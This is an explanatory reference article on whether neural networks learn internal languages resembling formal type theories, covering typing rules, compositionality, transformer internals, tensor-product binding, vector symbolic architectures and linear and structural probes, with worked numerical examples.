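# Do neural networks learn internal languages that resemble formal type theories?

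## What is a type theory, and when would a network have learned one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers in small steps until the program does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Between input and output, a network handles only vectors, which are lists of numbers, yet larger networks write programs, parse sentences and solve problems in logic. Logicians, linguists and computer scientists describe these activities using symbols, rules for combining them, and types. A type is a category that determines what an expression can combine with and what kind of result follows. A type theory is a formal system of expressions and types, with rules that determine which expression has which type.

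Researchers disagree about whether training leads networks to develop something like a type theory internally, partly because the same name is often used for three different claims. The first is that a network's representations have parts, the second is that rules combine those parts, and the third is that the rules are typed. The second and third claims each need evidence beyond what supports the claim before it.

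### Terms, types and judgements

Bertrand Russell introduced types after he found a paradox in naive set theory. To avoid it, he sorted mathematical objects into kinds (propositions, objects, properties of objects and so on). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) traces the later steps. Alonzo Church rebuilt the idea on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, and added a type for the functions from any one type to another. Per Martin-Löf then allowed types to depend on values. Programmers also adopted types early, at first to distinguish whole numbers from decimal ones.

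The expressions of a type theory are called terms. For example, if `s` is a text and `len` is a function that returns the length of a text, then `s`, `len` and `len s` (`len` applied to `s`) are all terms. Every well-formed term has a type, such as `String` for texts, `Int` for whole numbers, or `A → B` for functions that take something of type A and return something of type B. A context, written Γ, is a list of variables with their assumed types. Statements in a type theory are called judgements, and the main form is Γ ⊢ a : A, which reads "in the context Γ, the term a has type A". Martin-Löf's theory also has other forms, such as the judgement that two types are equal.

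Typing rules derive the type of a whole expression from the types of its parts. The most important is the application rule, with its premises above the line and its conclusion below:

```
Γ ⊢ f : A → B        Γ ⊢ a : A
------------------------------
         Γ ⊢ f a : B
```

If f is a function that takes an A and returns a B, and a is an A, then f applied to a is a B. The letters are placeholders, so this one rule covers every function and argument in the language.

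In a context with the entries `len : String → Int`, `inc : Int → Int` (a function that adds one) and `s : String`, the expression `inc (len s)` is well typed, as the following steps show.

1. `len : String → Int`, from the context.
2. `s : String`, from the context.
3. `len s : Int`, by the application rule from lines 1 and 2, with String for A and Int for B.
4. `inc : Int → Int`, from the context.
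5. `inc (len s) : Int`, by the application rule from lines 4 and 3, with Int for both A and B.

The term `inc s` is ill typed because it has no derivation. Only the application rule produces a term of this shape. With `inc` in place of f, the type A must be Int, so the rule requires the premise `s : Int`. But the context contains `s : String`, and no rule here turns a String into an Int.

None of these steps required running a function or knowing what the text was. The derivation holds whether the text is a four-letter word or a novel, and `inc s` is ill typed even if the text is the single character "7". If we run the program with `s` set to "cats", `len s` gives 4 and `inc (len s)` gives 5. Each expression has a type and a value (Int and 5 for `inc (len s)`), and we work out both from the inside of the brackets outwards.

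A system with only application is small, but adding variables and function abstraction turns it into a programming language. Suppose we add the assumption `x : String` to the context and derive `inc (len x) : Int`. The abstraction rule then lets us drop the assumption and conclude `λx. inc (len x) : String → Int`, where λx marks x as the input of a new function. Any term of type String can replace x, and substituting `s` gives back `inc (len s)`.

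Dependent types go further by letting a type refer to a term. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the type Aⁿ of sequences with exactly n entries of type A. It is defined by A⁰ = 1, where 1 is a type with a single element, and Aⁿ⁺¹ = A × Aⁿ. The type A³ is therefore A × (A × (A × 1)), so checking a type can involve a calculation. In such a system, a type can express practically any property of a program, and a proposition can be the type of its own proofs. The plain function type A → B is the special case of a dependent function type in which the output's type does not depend on the input's value.

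Types can also describe ordinary sentences. Richard Montague, who founded modern formal semantics around 1970, held that one theory could cover both everyday languages such as English and the formal languages that logicians construct, because they do not differ in any way that matters to the theory. In a typed grammar, "sleeps" is a function that takes a noun phrase and returns a sentence, so "the kitten sleeps" is well typed, while "sleeps sleeps" is ill typed for the same reason as `inc s`.

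### What a network consists of

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. In this report, a representation is the vector of activations that a network computes at some layer for an input or part of one.

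Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this step as xᵢ⁰ = W_E[tᵢ] + pᵢ. The matrix W_E holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, W_E[tᵢ] is the vector for token tᵢ, and pᵢ is a vector that encodes the token's position i. Most recent models omit pᵢ and add position information later, in the attention mechanism.

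From then on each token position has a vector of its own, and layer after layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The layers come in pairs: an attention layer, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of the ordinary units above. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one such pair as follows, with a rescaling step left out:

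```
h′  = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(h₍ℓ₋₁₎)
h₍ℓ₎ = h′ + MLP(h′)
```

The vector h at layer ℓ is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer starts by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix, which interpretability researchers call "reading from" the stream, and ends by adding the result of another matrix multiplication to the vector, which they call "writing to" the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

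Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another; the MLP treats each position separately. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores the query at one position against the keys at others by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream. In an example from *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), the query at a verb may encode that the verb needs a direct object, the key at a noun that it could be one, and the value that the noun is "John". In a language model that writes from left to right, the heads gather such information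 from earlier tokens and merge it into the current token's vector (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The designer fixes the shape of the matrices and training sets their values, so nobody writes a rule that matches the verb with an object. Russin and colleagues note that transformers start with no explicit rules and no special sensitivity to the constituents of a sentence, so anything that resembles a typing rule has to come from training.

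A type theory may also be hard to spot in a network that has learned one. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. A part of a representation may therefore be a direction that runs across hundreds of coordinates. Single neurons inside the MLPs are not a reliable guide either, because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector can carry information that nothing later in the network uses.

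### The principle of compositionality

A system is compositional if the contents of the parts and the way they combine determine the content of the whole. Applied to the meanings of sentences, this is the principle of compositionality. It is often named after Gottlob Frege, though Rudolf Carnap was the first philosopher to state it explicitly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives a strict version, in which the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its simple parts. On this version, earlier remarks in a conversation and the speaker's intentions do not directly affect the expression's meaning.

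The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science analyzes the sentence "the kitten sleeps quietly". One function combines the meanings of "the" and "kitten" into a meaning α, another combines those of "sleeps" and "quietly" into β, and a third combines α and β into the meaning of the sentence. On this account, people can understand new sentences because they need only the words and the grammar. The account also explains systematicity, which means that anyone who can process one combination of parts can also process its rearrangements. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

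The principle of compositionality needs sharpening before it can serve as a claim about the insides of a network. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the usual definitions allow any semantics to be recast as compositional, provided that the meanings can be abstract enough. Showing that a network can be described compositionally therefore shows very little. The same entry distinguishes three senses of compositionality. Process compositionality requires the system to actually carry out the computations that the analysis describes. State compositionality requires only that the structure in question permit such an analysis. For example, the phrase "better late than never" can be analyzed into parts, but speakers may retrieve it whole from memory. Outcome compositionality concerns only inputs and outputs. An internal language here means a system of representations inside a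 network, with parts and rules of combination, that the network uses to produce its output, so it requires process compositionality.

The principle also doesn't require types. The untyped version of Church's lambda calculus is fully compositional, yet one can apply any term in it to any other, or even to itself. So a network could combine its representations by general rules and still have nothing that corresponds to a type.

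### Five conditions

The following five conditions are this reference's own test for whether a network has learned a type theory. They come from asking what a network would need in order to follow the application rule. Other authors use different criteria.

1. Separable parts. The representation of a whole contains representations of its parts, and one can recover each part and change it without disturbing the rest. In "cats chase dogs" it should be possible to exchange the cats for birds and leave the chasing and the dogs as they were.
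2. Binding to roles. Each part is tied to the position that it occupies. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same parts, and their representations have to differ in who does the chasing.
3. Categories that restrict combination. Parts fall into categories, and the categories settle what goes with what. They must not be a by-product of surface cues such as spelling, position or a suggestive name: a variable that a programmer has named `count` but filled with text belongs with the texts.
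4. General rules. One rule yields the category and the content of a whole from the categories and contents of its parts. It works for combinations that never occurred in training, and for new parts as soon as their own category and content are available.
5. Recursion. The result of the rule can go back in as a part, and the result of that again, to growing depth.

Parts come first because the other conditions cannot be stated without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about road signs. A sign may show an arrow, a distance and the badges of two motorways, and we need some idea of which of these are constituents and how they go together before it makes sense to ask whether road signs are compositional.

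Condition 5 requires growing depth but not unlimited depth, which no physical system could deliver. Linguists make the same allowance for people, who could in principle keep adding clauses to a sentence forever but in practice run out of memory and patience. It would count against a network if it began to fail exactly where the nesting in its training examples ended. The condition concerns nesting, although "recursion" in programming can also mean a function that calls itself. Church's simply typed calculus has no such functions, and every program in it halts, but its terms can nest to any depth.

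All five conditions require the network to use the part, role, category or rule in producing its output, rather than merely that an observer can read it off the activations. Barez and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition of a feature, a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Looking back on 2016 to 2019, when researchers compiled a long catalogue of information present in activations, they advise care about what its presence shows.

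Suppose some direction in the residual stream separates expressions of type Int from expressions of type String, and a researcher shifts the representation of `s` along it towards Int. If the network now handles `inc s` as it would any legitimate call, it was using the category. If the output doesn't change, the direction may be an unused by-product of something else. Even then some doubt would remain, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the structure the researcher found may be only one of several that carry the same concept.

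The first two conditions give structure without types. A paper form with one box for "function" and another for "argument" has this kind of structure. A person can fill it in with `inc` and `len s`, which is a well-typed expression, or just as correctly with `inc` and `s`, which is not. In both cases the boxes are full and either entry can be changed without touching the other. The form also distinguishes `inc s` from `s inc`, but nothing about it shows that `inc s` makes no sense. A network that stores who did what to whom may likewise have structure without types, and evidence that it stores this accurately, however strong, will not show that it has types.

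A type theory needs all five conditions, as the application rule shows. The term `f a` has two parts (condition 1) with different roles, since `inc len` is not `len inc` (condition 2). The type of `a` must be exactly the type `f` takes, which excludes `inc s` (condition 3). The letters can stand for anything, so the rule also applies to functions defined later (condition 4). The conclusion, `f a : B`, has the same form as the premises, so line 3 of the derivation above could serve as a premise of line 5 (condition 5). Without condition 3, the system would be close to the untyped lambda calculus. Without condition 4, it would be only a list of approved expressions, however long, and without condition 5, no derivation could continue past `len s`.

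Conditions 1 and 2 cover one of the three claims, that representations have parts. The claim that rules combine those parts also needs conditions 4 and 5, at least as far as they concern content. The claim that the rules are typed needs condition 3 and the requirement in condition 4 that the rule deliver a category. Even a network that met all five conditions would have only the application rule. Variables, function abstraction and dependent types would each need separate evidence.

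### A lookup table, a calculator and a type checker

Three familiar devices, all much better understood than any language model, give an idea of how strict the conditions are.

| Condition | Lookup table | Pocket calculator with brackets | Compiler's type checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separable parts | no | yes | yes |
| 2. Binding to roles | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Categories that restrict combination | no | hardly | yes |
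| 4. General rules | no | for content | for types |
| 5. Recursion | no | yes, up to a limit | yes |

A well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans, retold by Russin and colleagues, illustrates the lookup table. A toy language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), which makes 100 possible sentences, such as Fa, Fb and Ga. One speaker has learned the names, the predicates and a rule for combining a predicate with a name. Another has learned 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. On those 100 sentences, the two give the same answers. W. V. O. Quine and Crispin Wright, among others, doubted that behaviour could ever distinguish the two kinds of speaker.

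Evans thought that a test could distinguish a speaker who has learned a rule from one who has memorized a list of sentences. If both learn a new name, z, from the single sentence Fz, the speaker with the rule gains ten sentences, including Gz and Hz, while the speaker with the list gains only Fz. Machine-learning researchers now test networks in much the same way, by leaving some combinations out of the training data.

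How a table stores its entries also matters. If a machine finds the entry for Fa by going to row F and column a, then the predicate and the name are separate, each has its own role, and one can replace either with another. This grid meets conditions 1 and 2. It still has no rule, because someone had to fill in each of the 100 cells, and a new name adds a column of empty ones. The conditions concern how a machine produces its answers, so two machines with identical answers can meet different conditions.

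A pocket calculator with brackets does far better. It holds its operands in separate registers, distinguishes 7 − 4 from 4 − 7, and can add pairs of numbers that nobody has entered before. It can use the result of (3 + 4) in (3 + 4) × 2, and expressions can be nested until it has no room for another open bracket. But every value in it is a number, so no value can be of the wrong kind for an operation. Division by zero produces an error, but 0 is still a number, and the error comes from its value rather than its type. The keys do fall into two categories, digits and operators, and the calculator rejects some sequences of keys, which is why the table has "hardly" rather than "no". A calculator therefore has compositional rules and almost no types, and a network that does arithmetic well could be like this.

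Before a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, its type checker checks the code. Given `inc (len s)`, the compiler first builds a tree. The top node applies `inc` to an argument that is itself an application, of `len` to `s`. The checker works from the leaves up. It looks up `len` and `s` in its list of variables, confirms that their types fit, and records Int for `len s`. It then compares Int with the input type of `inc` and records Int for the whole expression. These steps are the five lines of the derivation above. Renaming `s` to `number` would not make `inc s` pass, because the checker uses the declared type.

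The checker computes only categories, not contents, and the code that the compiler generates produces the 5 from "cats". Together, the checker and the generated code fully meet condition 4. In many languages, the compiler discards the types after checking them. The finished program then contains no record of Int or String, yet it never applies `inc` to a text. Similarly, a network trained almost entirely on well-typed code might respect the types of that code without representing any of them. Outputs that conform to a type system are therefore not enough to show that the network has one internally.

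### The language inside and the language on the page

That possibility matters most for language models, because their output is itself in a language, often one with strict rules. When a model writes a correct program, typing rules apply to the text, but this doesn't show that the model applied them. Similarly, Evans's two speakers use the same 100 sentences, but only one of them has a rule. Russin and colleagues argue that a compositional analysis of a human language works as an explanation only if the speaker really uses the compositional system, since the same language may also admit a non-compositional analysis.

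A network that plays chess or labels photographs writes no sentences, but it might still have an internal language. The chess network's language, for example, might have pieces, squares and threats as its parts. A network that writes code may have internal categories that differ from the programming language's types. They could be coarser, with all numbers lumped together, or finer, with a separate category for numbers used as list positions. A search for the textbook types might miss them.

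Language models complicate the distinction somewhat, because each token they write becomes part of their input. A model that writes out the intermediate steps of a problem can use that text in place of its activations. It might handle an expression nested ten deep by writing down one layer of brackets at a time, but the nested structure would then be in the text. Condition 5 requires the network to nest its own representations, so to test for it, the model has to answer immediately, without writing out the steps.

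Behaviour is still evidence of internal structure. Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, that thinking happens in a compositional code, rests largely on what people can say and understand, and Evans's test with the new name uses only answers to questions. Russin and colleagues remark that one could, in principle, also look for the structure in the speaker's internal states. This was hardly practical with people, so linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition relied on behaviour instead. But anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, alter any of them and run the same sentence again.

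## How can a vector hold a structured expression?

A language model's activations on `inc (len s)` are lists of numbers, with no brackets to mark the structure. To look for the expression in those numbers, a researcher needs a hypothesis about how a vector could encode it. Most interpretability research assumes that a representation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Such a sum includes the parts of the expression but doesn't show which function applies to which argument. An older proposal from cognitive science preserves this information by multiplying each part's vector by a vector for its role before adding.

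### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction in activation space and represents an input as the sum of its concept vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the general form as

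```
f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ) a₁ + z₂(ℓ) a₂ + … + zₘ(ℓ) aₘ
```

Here ℓ is a text, f(ℓ) is the vector of activations, and each aᵢ is the fixed vector of one concept. The number zᵢ(ℓ) is the strength of that concept in the text. It can be a matter of degree, such as how positive the tone is, or it can be 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it isn't.

Garg and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that later layers can recover each strength with a linear operation. This operation takes the dot product of f(ℓ) with a probe vector, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The probe vector for "cat" must have a dot product of 1 with the concept vector for "cat" and close to 0 with every other concept vector. It doesn't have to point in the same direction as the concept vector for "cat".

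A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three vectors of length 1 fit into a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If one concept is present, its vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, and a unit that replaces negative values with zero removes the −0.5s. If two are present, adding their vectors gives a sum whose dot products with the three vectors are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts can still be identified. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero and none of the concepts can be detected.

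Superposition therefore works when few concepts occur at once, and much better in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose at most k of m concepts are present in any text. If the dot product of any two concept vectors is below ε/k, the interference from k concepts totals less than ε. Garg and colleagues show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for this, and that linear probes need nearly that many. Non-linear methods need only about k log(m/k).

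A sum can be split into parts in many ways, so the concepts may be only a convenient description rather than something really in the vector. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a partial answer. If the inputs exhibit the concepts in sufficiently rich combinations, with at most K at a time, then any other efficient set of concepts that describes the same vectors exactly must use at least 2K concepts at once for some input.

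Some concepts in a network don't each have a single direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The model's vectors for the car's positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly, but when they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped. In language models, the vectors for the months of the year similarly form a loop. Each point on a loop in a plane is still a sum of two vectors, with the cosine and sine of an angle as their strengths, but neither strength represents a month by itself. Whether this counts as linear depends on the definition, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the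 term "linear representation hypothesis" covers a family of hypotheses.

### The binding problem

Even where the hypothesis holds, a plain sum ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, cats + chase + dogs. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) points out that a sum also loses grouping, because (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d). The binding problem is the question of how a network can tie each part to its place.

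One could keep the sum and give each combination of word and role its own concept, such as cats-as-subject or cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely in language models because it requires so many concepts. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, there would be a million. Superposition might let a network represent that many, but if their vectors are unrelated, the network would have to learn cats-as-subject and cats-as-object separately, like Evans's speaker who learned 100 separate facts.

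Another option is to reserve a block of units for each role. Most early networks for structured data did this. One model of reading had a block for each letter of a four-letter word, so it could not represent longer words.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a more general solution, which includes the reserved blocks as a special case. He treats a structure as a set of fillers, each with a role, and gives every filler a vector f and every role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. Adding up the tables for all the pairs gives the tensor product representation of the structure. McCoy and colleagues use a slightly wider version:

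```
W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b
```

The matrix W turns the summed table into a vector of the required length, and b is a fixed vector that shifts the result.

Take cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. A plain sum gives (1, 1) for both. With tensor products, each row belongs to an entry of the filler vector and each column to an entry of the role vector:

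```
cats chase dogs = cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object

    1 0       0 0       1 0
    0 0   +   0 1   =   0 1

dogs chase cats = dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object

    0 0       0 1       0 1
    1 0   +   0 0   =   1 0
```

To find the subject of a sentence, we multiply its matrix by the subject vector, which means taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0). The first matrix gives (1, 0), the vector for cats, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. This operation is called unbinding. We can also use it to find the role of the cats, by taking the dot product of each column with the cats vector.

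To replace the cats with birds, we subtract cats ⊗ subject and add birds ⊗ subject, which leaves the dogs unchanged. A tensor product representation therefore provides separable parts and binding to roles (conditions 1 and 2), as long as the network uses them.

Writing the example's matrices as the lists (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) makes the structure easy to see. Most choices of W and b stretch, rotate and shift the space, so the numbers look arbitrary. But if W never sends two different matrices to the same vector, one can reverse the transformation and unbind as before.

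The formula doesn't specify the roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the string 337, the digit 7 may have the role "third from the left" or "last". A letter's role can also be its pair of neighbours, although a scheme that records only which letters have which neighbours cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa". Experiments that look for tensor products in trained networks therefore always test the formula together with some choice of roles.

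### When unbinding is exact

Unbinding with the role vector itself worked because the two role vectors were perpendicular. Suppose the object vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead. "Cats chase dogs" then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the cats vector plus 0.6 times the dogs vector. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) returns exactly (1, 0), the cats vector, because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Garg and colleagues require a probe vector to do the same for a concept.

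Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role in a structure if each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An N-dimensional space can have at most N linearly independent vectors, so exact unbinding needs at least as many role dimensions as the structure has occupied roles.

Beyond that limit, the representation gets worse gradually. For random role vectors of length 1, Smolensky calculated that the average interference between two roles is proportional to 1/√N. Each added binding increases the total interference, which eventually becomes as large as the correct filler. The number of bindings needed to reach that point grows with √N, and by his formula it is about 40 when N is 1,000.

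### Nested expressions

To encode a structure inside a structure, one multiplies by a role for each level. With the roles fun (function) and arg (argument), the expression `inc (len s)` becomes

```
inc ⊗ fun  +  len ⊗ fun ⊗ arg  +  s ⊗ arg ⊗ arg
```

The middle term places `len` as the function within the argument. If we unbind arg from the right-hand end, the `inc` term drops out and len ⊗ fun + s ⊗ arg remains. This is the encoding of `len s` on its own, so we can take it apart in the same way. For strings, Smolensky showed that a single linear operation removes the first symbol and moves the rest up, whatever the symbols are. These operations act on the form of an expression and do not compute its value.

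The drawback is that the vectors grow quickly with depth. If filler vectors have F entries and role vectors have R, symbols at depth d need F × Rᵈ dimensions, according to *Compositional Distributional Cognition* (2016). With F = 100 and R = 2, that is 200 dimensions at depth 1, 3,200 at depth 5 and 102,400 at depth 10. With R = 10, depth 5 needs ten million. The psychologist Gary Marcus got a figure of the same order of magnitude for five levels in 2001 and, as *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) recounts, called the scheme "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

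### Vector symbolic architectures

Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by keeping every vector at the same length D, however complex the structure. They bind two vectors with an operation that returns a third vector of length D, and they combine bindings by addition. Kleyko and colleagues describe these operations as ways of compressing the table of products:

| Architecture | Originator | Binding operation | What it keeps of the table |
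|---|---|---|---|
| Holographic Reduced Representations | Plate | circular convolution | sums along wrapped diagonals |
| Multiply-Add-Permute | Gayler | entry-by-entry multiplication | the main diagonal |
| Binary Spatter Codes | Kanerva | exclusive or of bits | the main diagonal, with "exclusive or" in place of multiplication |

W can include such a compression, so McCoy and colleagues count all the major architectures as special cases of their formula, given suitable filler and role vectors. Some architectures also rescale or threshold the sum afterwards, which a matrix cannot do.

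For the 2 × 2 matrices above, circular convolution adds the two entries on each diagonal. "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 2), so the sentences remain distinct. But cats ⊗ subject and dogs ⊗ object both become (1, 0), so that vector could have come from either. In practice, the vectors are long and random, so such collisions turn into noise. Unbinding then returns an approximate filler, and a clean-up step replaces it with the most similar vector in a stored list.

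Deeper expressions still need more dimensions, even when the vector has the same length at every level. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) analyses trees in which each node is the rescaled sum of its children, each multiplied by its role. In a binary tree, a binding's effect on the final vector halves with each level, while the noise falls only with the square root of the number of dimensions. One more level therefore takes roughly four times as many dimensions. The paper puts the practical ceiling at the ordinary nesting depth of natural language. This limit applies to a single vector with a linear readout, but a transformer has a vector for every token and could spread a nested expression over several of them.

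### Every filler fits every role

In Smolensky's definition, any filler can go with any role. The product of a filler and a role is always defined, so inc ⊗ fun + s ⊗ arg encodes the ill-typed `inc s` just as well as len ⊗ fun + s ⊗ arg encodes `len s`, and unbinding recovers its parts just as exactly. Kleyko and colleagues list the representation of typed variables among the challenges that the linguist Ray Jackendoff posed for neural networks in 2002. A role vector can serve as a variable, but it doesn't restrict what may fill it.

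*Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) encodes trees with the roles left daughter, right daughter and mother, and includes grammatical categories among the fillers. One could store types such as Int or String alongside an expression in the same way, but this would not by itself ensure that expressions are well typed. The formula would encode `inc s` with the label Int as readily as `inc (len s)`, unless some other computation compared the argument's type with the type the function takes.

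Smolensky's treatment of strings shows what such a restriction could look like. A string has no gaps, so if its second position is empty, its third must be empty too. The vector space also contains sums with a third symbol but no second, so he defines the vectors of proper strings as a separate subset. He then proves that adding or removing a symbol at the front of a proper string always gives another vector in this subset. Well-typed expressions would likewise form a subset, and the network's weights would have to keep the results of its operations within it.

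## What does a successful probe show?

If well-typed expressions occupy a subset of a network's vector space, finding it by inspecting thousands of coordinates is impractical. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's representations. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the property is decodable from those representations. Researchers have argued since about 2019 over what else a probe's success shows.

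### How to train a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a code model represents the types of variables.

1. We collect programs and label every occurrence of a variable with its type. A compiler's type checker can supply the labels.
2. We run the model on the programs with its weights fixed, and record the vector h at one layer for each labelled token.
3. We set some of these vectors aside for testing.
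4. We train the probe on the rest. A linear probe computes Ah + b, which gives one score per type, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only A and b, in the direction that makes the correct labels more probable.
5. We measure the probe's accuracy on the test vectors, and repeat the procedure for other layers.

The split in step 3 can inflate a probe's score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes probes that predict slowly changing quantities along a sequence of tokens. A random split places each test position between training positions with nearly the same values. In one case, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when it was trained on the first fifth of the sequence and tested on the rest. The median over 240 cases fell only from 0.986 to 0.970. With programs, the same problem can arise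 if one function appears in both the training and the test set.

### The structural probe

Many early probes predicted a single label, such as a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire dependency parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" but four from "store", the word right before it.

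The probe is a matrix B that transforms the word vectors. Training fits B so that, for every pair of words in a sentence, the squared distance after the transformation comes close to the distance in the tree:

```
‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j
```

A small example shows why the distance is squared. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb. If B maps "chase" to (0, 0), "cats" to (1, 0) and "dogs" to (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. Squared distances can match any tree if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Unsquared distances would fail when a word had three dependents. Each dependent would have to be at distance 1 from the word and 2 from the other dependents, so every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points.

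To test the probe, Hewitt and Manning used it to compute the distance between every pair of words in a new sentence, then joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. They counted how many links matched a tree drawn by human annotators. The networks they tested included ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and BERT, an early transformer. Neither was trained on such trees.

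| Source of the tree | Links placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| Untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A second probe fitted the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree. With BERT-large, it identified the word at the top of the tree up to 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer. Increasing the transformed space beyond 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, so the trees took up only a small part of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions.

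These results suggest that the geometry reflects how words group together, but they don't show whether it also reflects who does what. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same distances and depths, with "cats" one link from "chase" in both. A perfect score would therefore not show that the network binds words to roles (condition 2). Other researchers later built probes that also cover the labels on the links.

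In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to code. A program's syntax tree has inner nodes, such as "if statement", that don't correspond to any one token, so they turned each tree into three lists from which it can be rebuilt. One list gives the order in which neighbouring tokens join, and the other two give the node labels. Their probe predicted these lists from a small subspace of the activations. It worked on five pretrained models, best in the middle layers. However, a syntax tree is not a typing derivation, because the ill-typed `inc s` has a valid syntax tree, just as `inc n` does when `n` is a number.

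### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to parse more accurately than their matrix, but such a probe might do the parsing itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. Their control task for part-of-speech probes assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "cats" draws "adverb", every occurrence of "cats" counts as an adverb. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

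For the first layer of ELMo, they obtained these figures:

```
linear probe:                  97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
probe with one hidden layer:   97.3 − 92.8 =  4.5
```

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can also learn nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The larger probe also often mistagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, the final -s and the word being a name, to form its own category.

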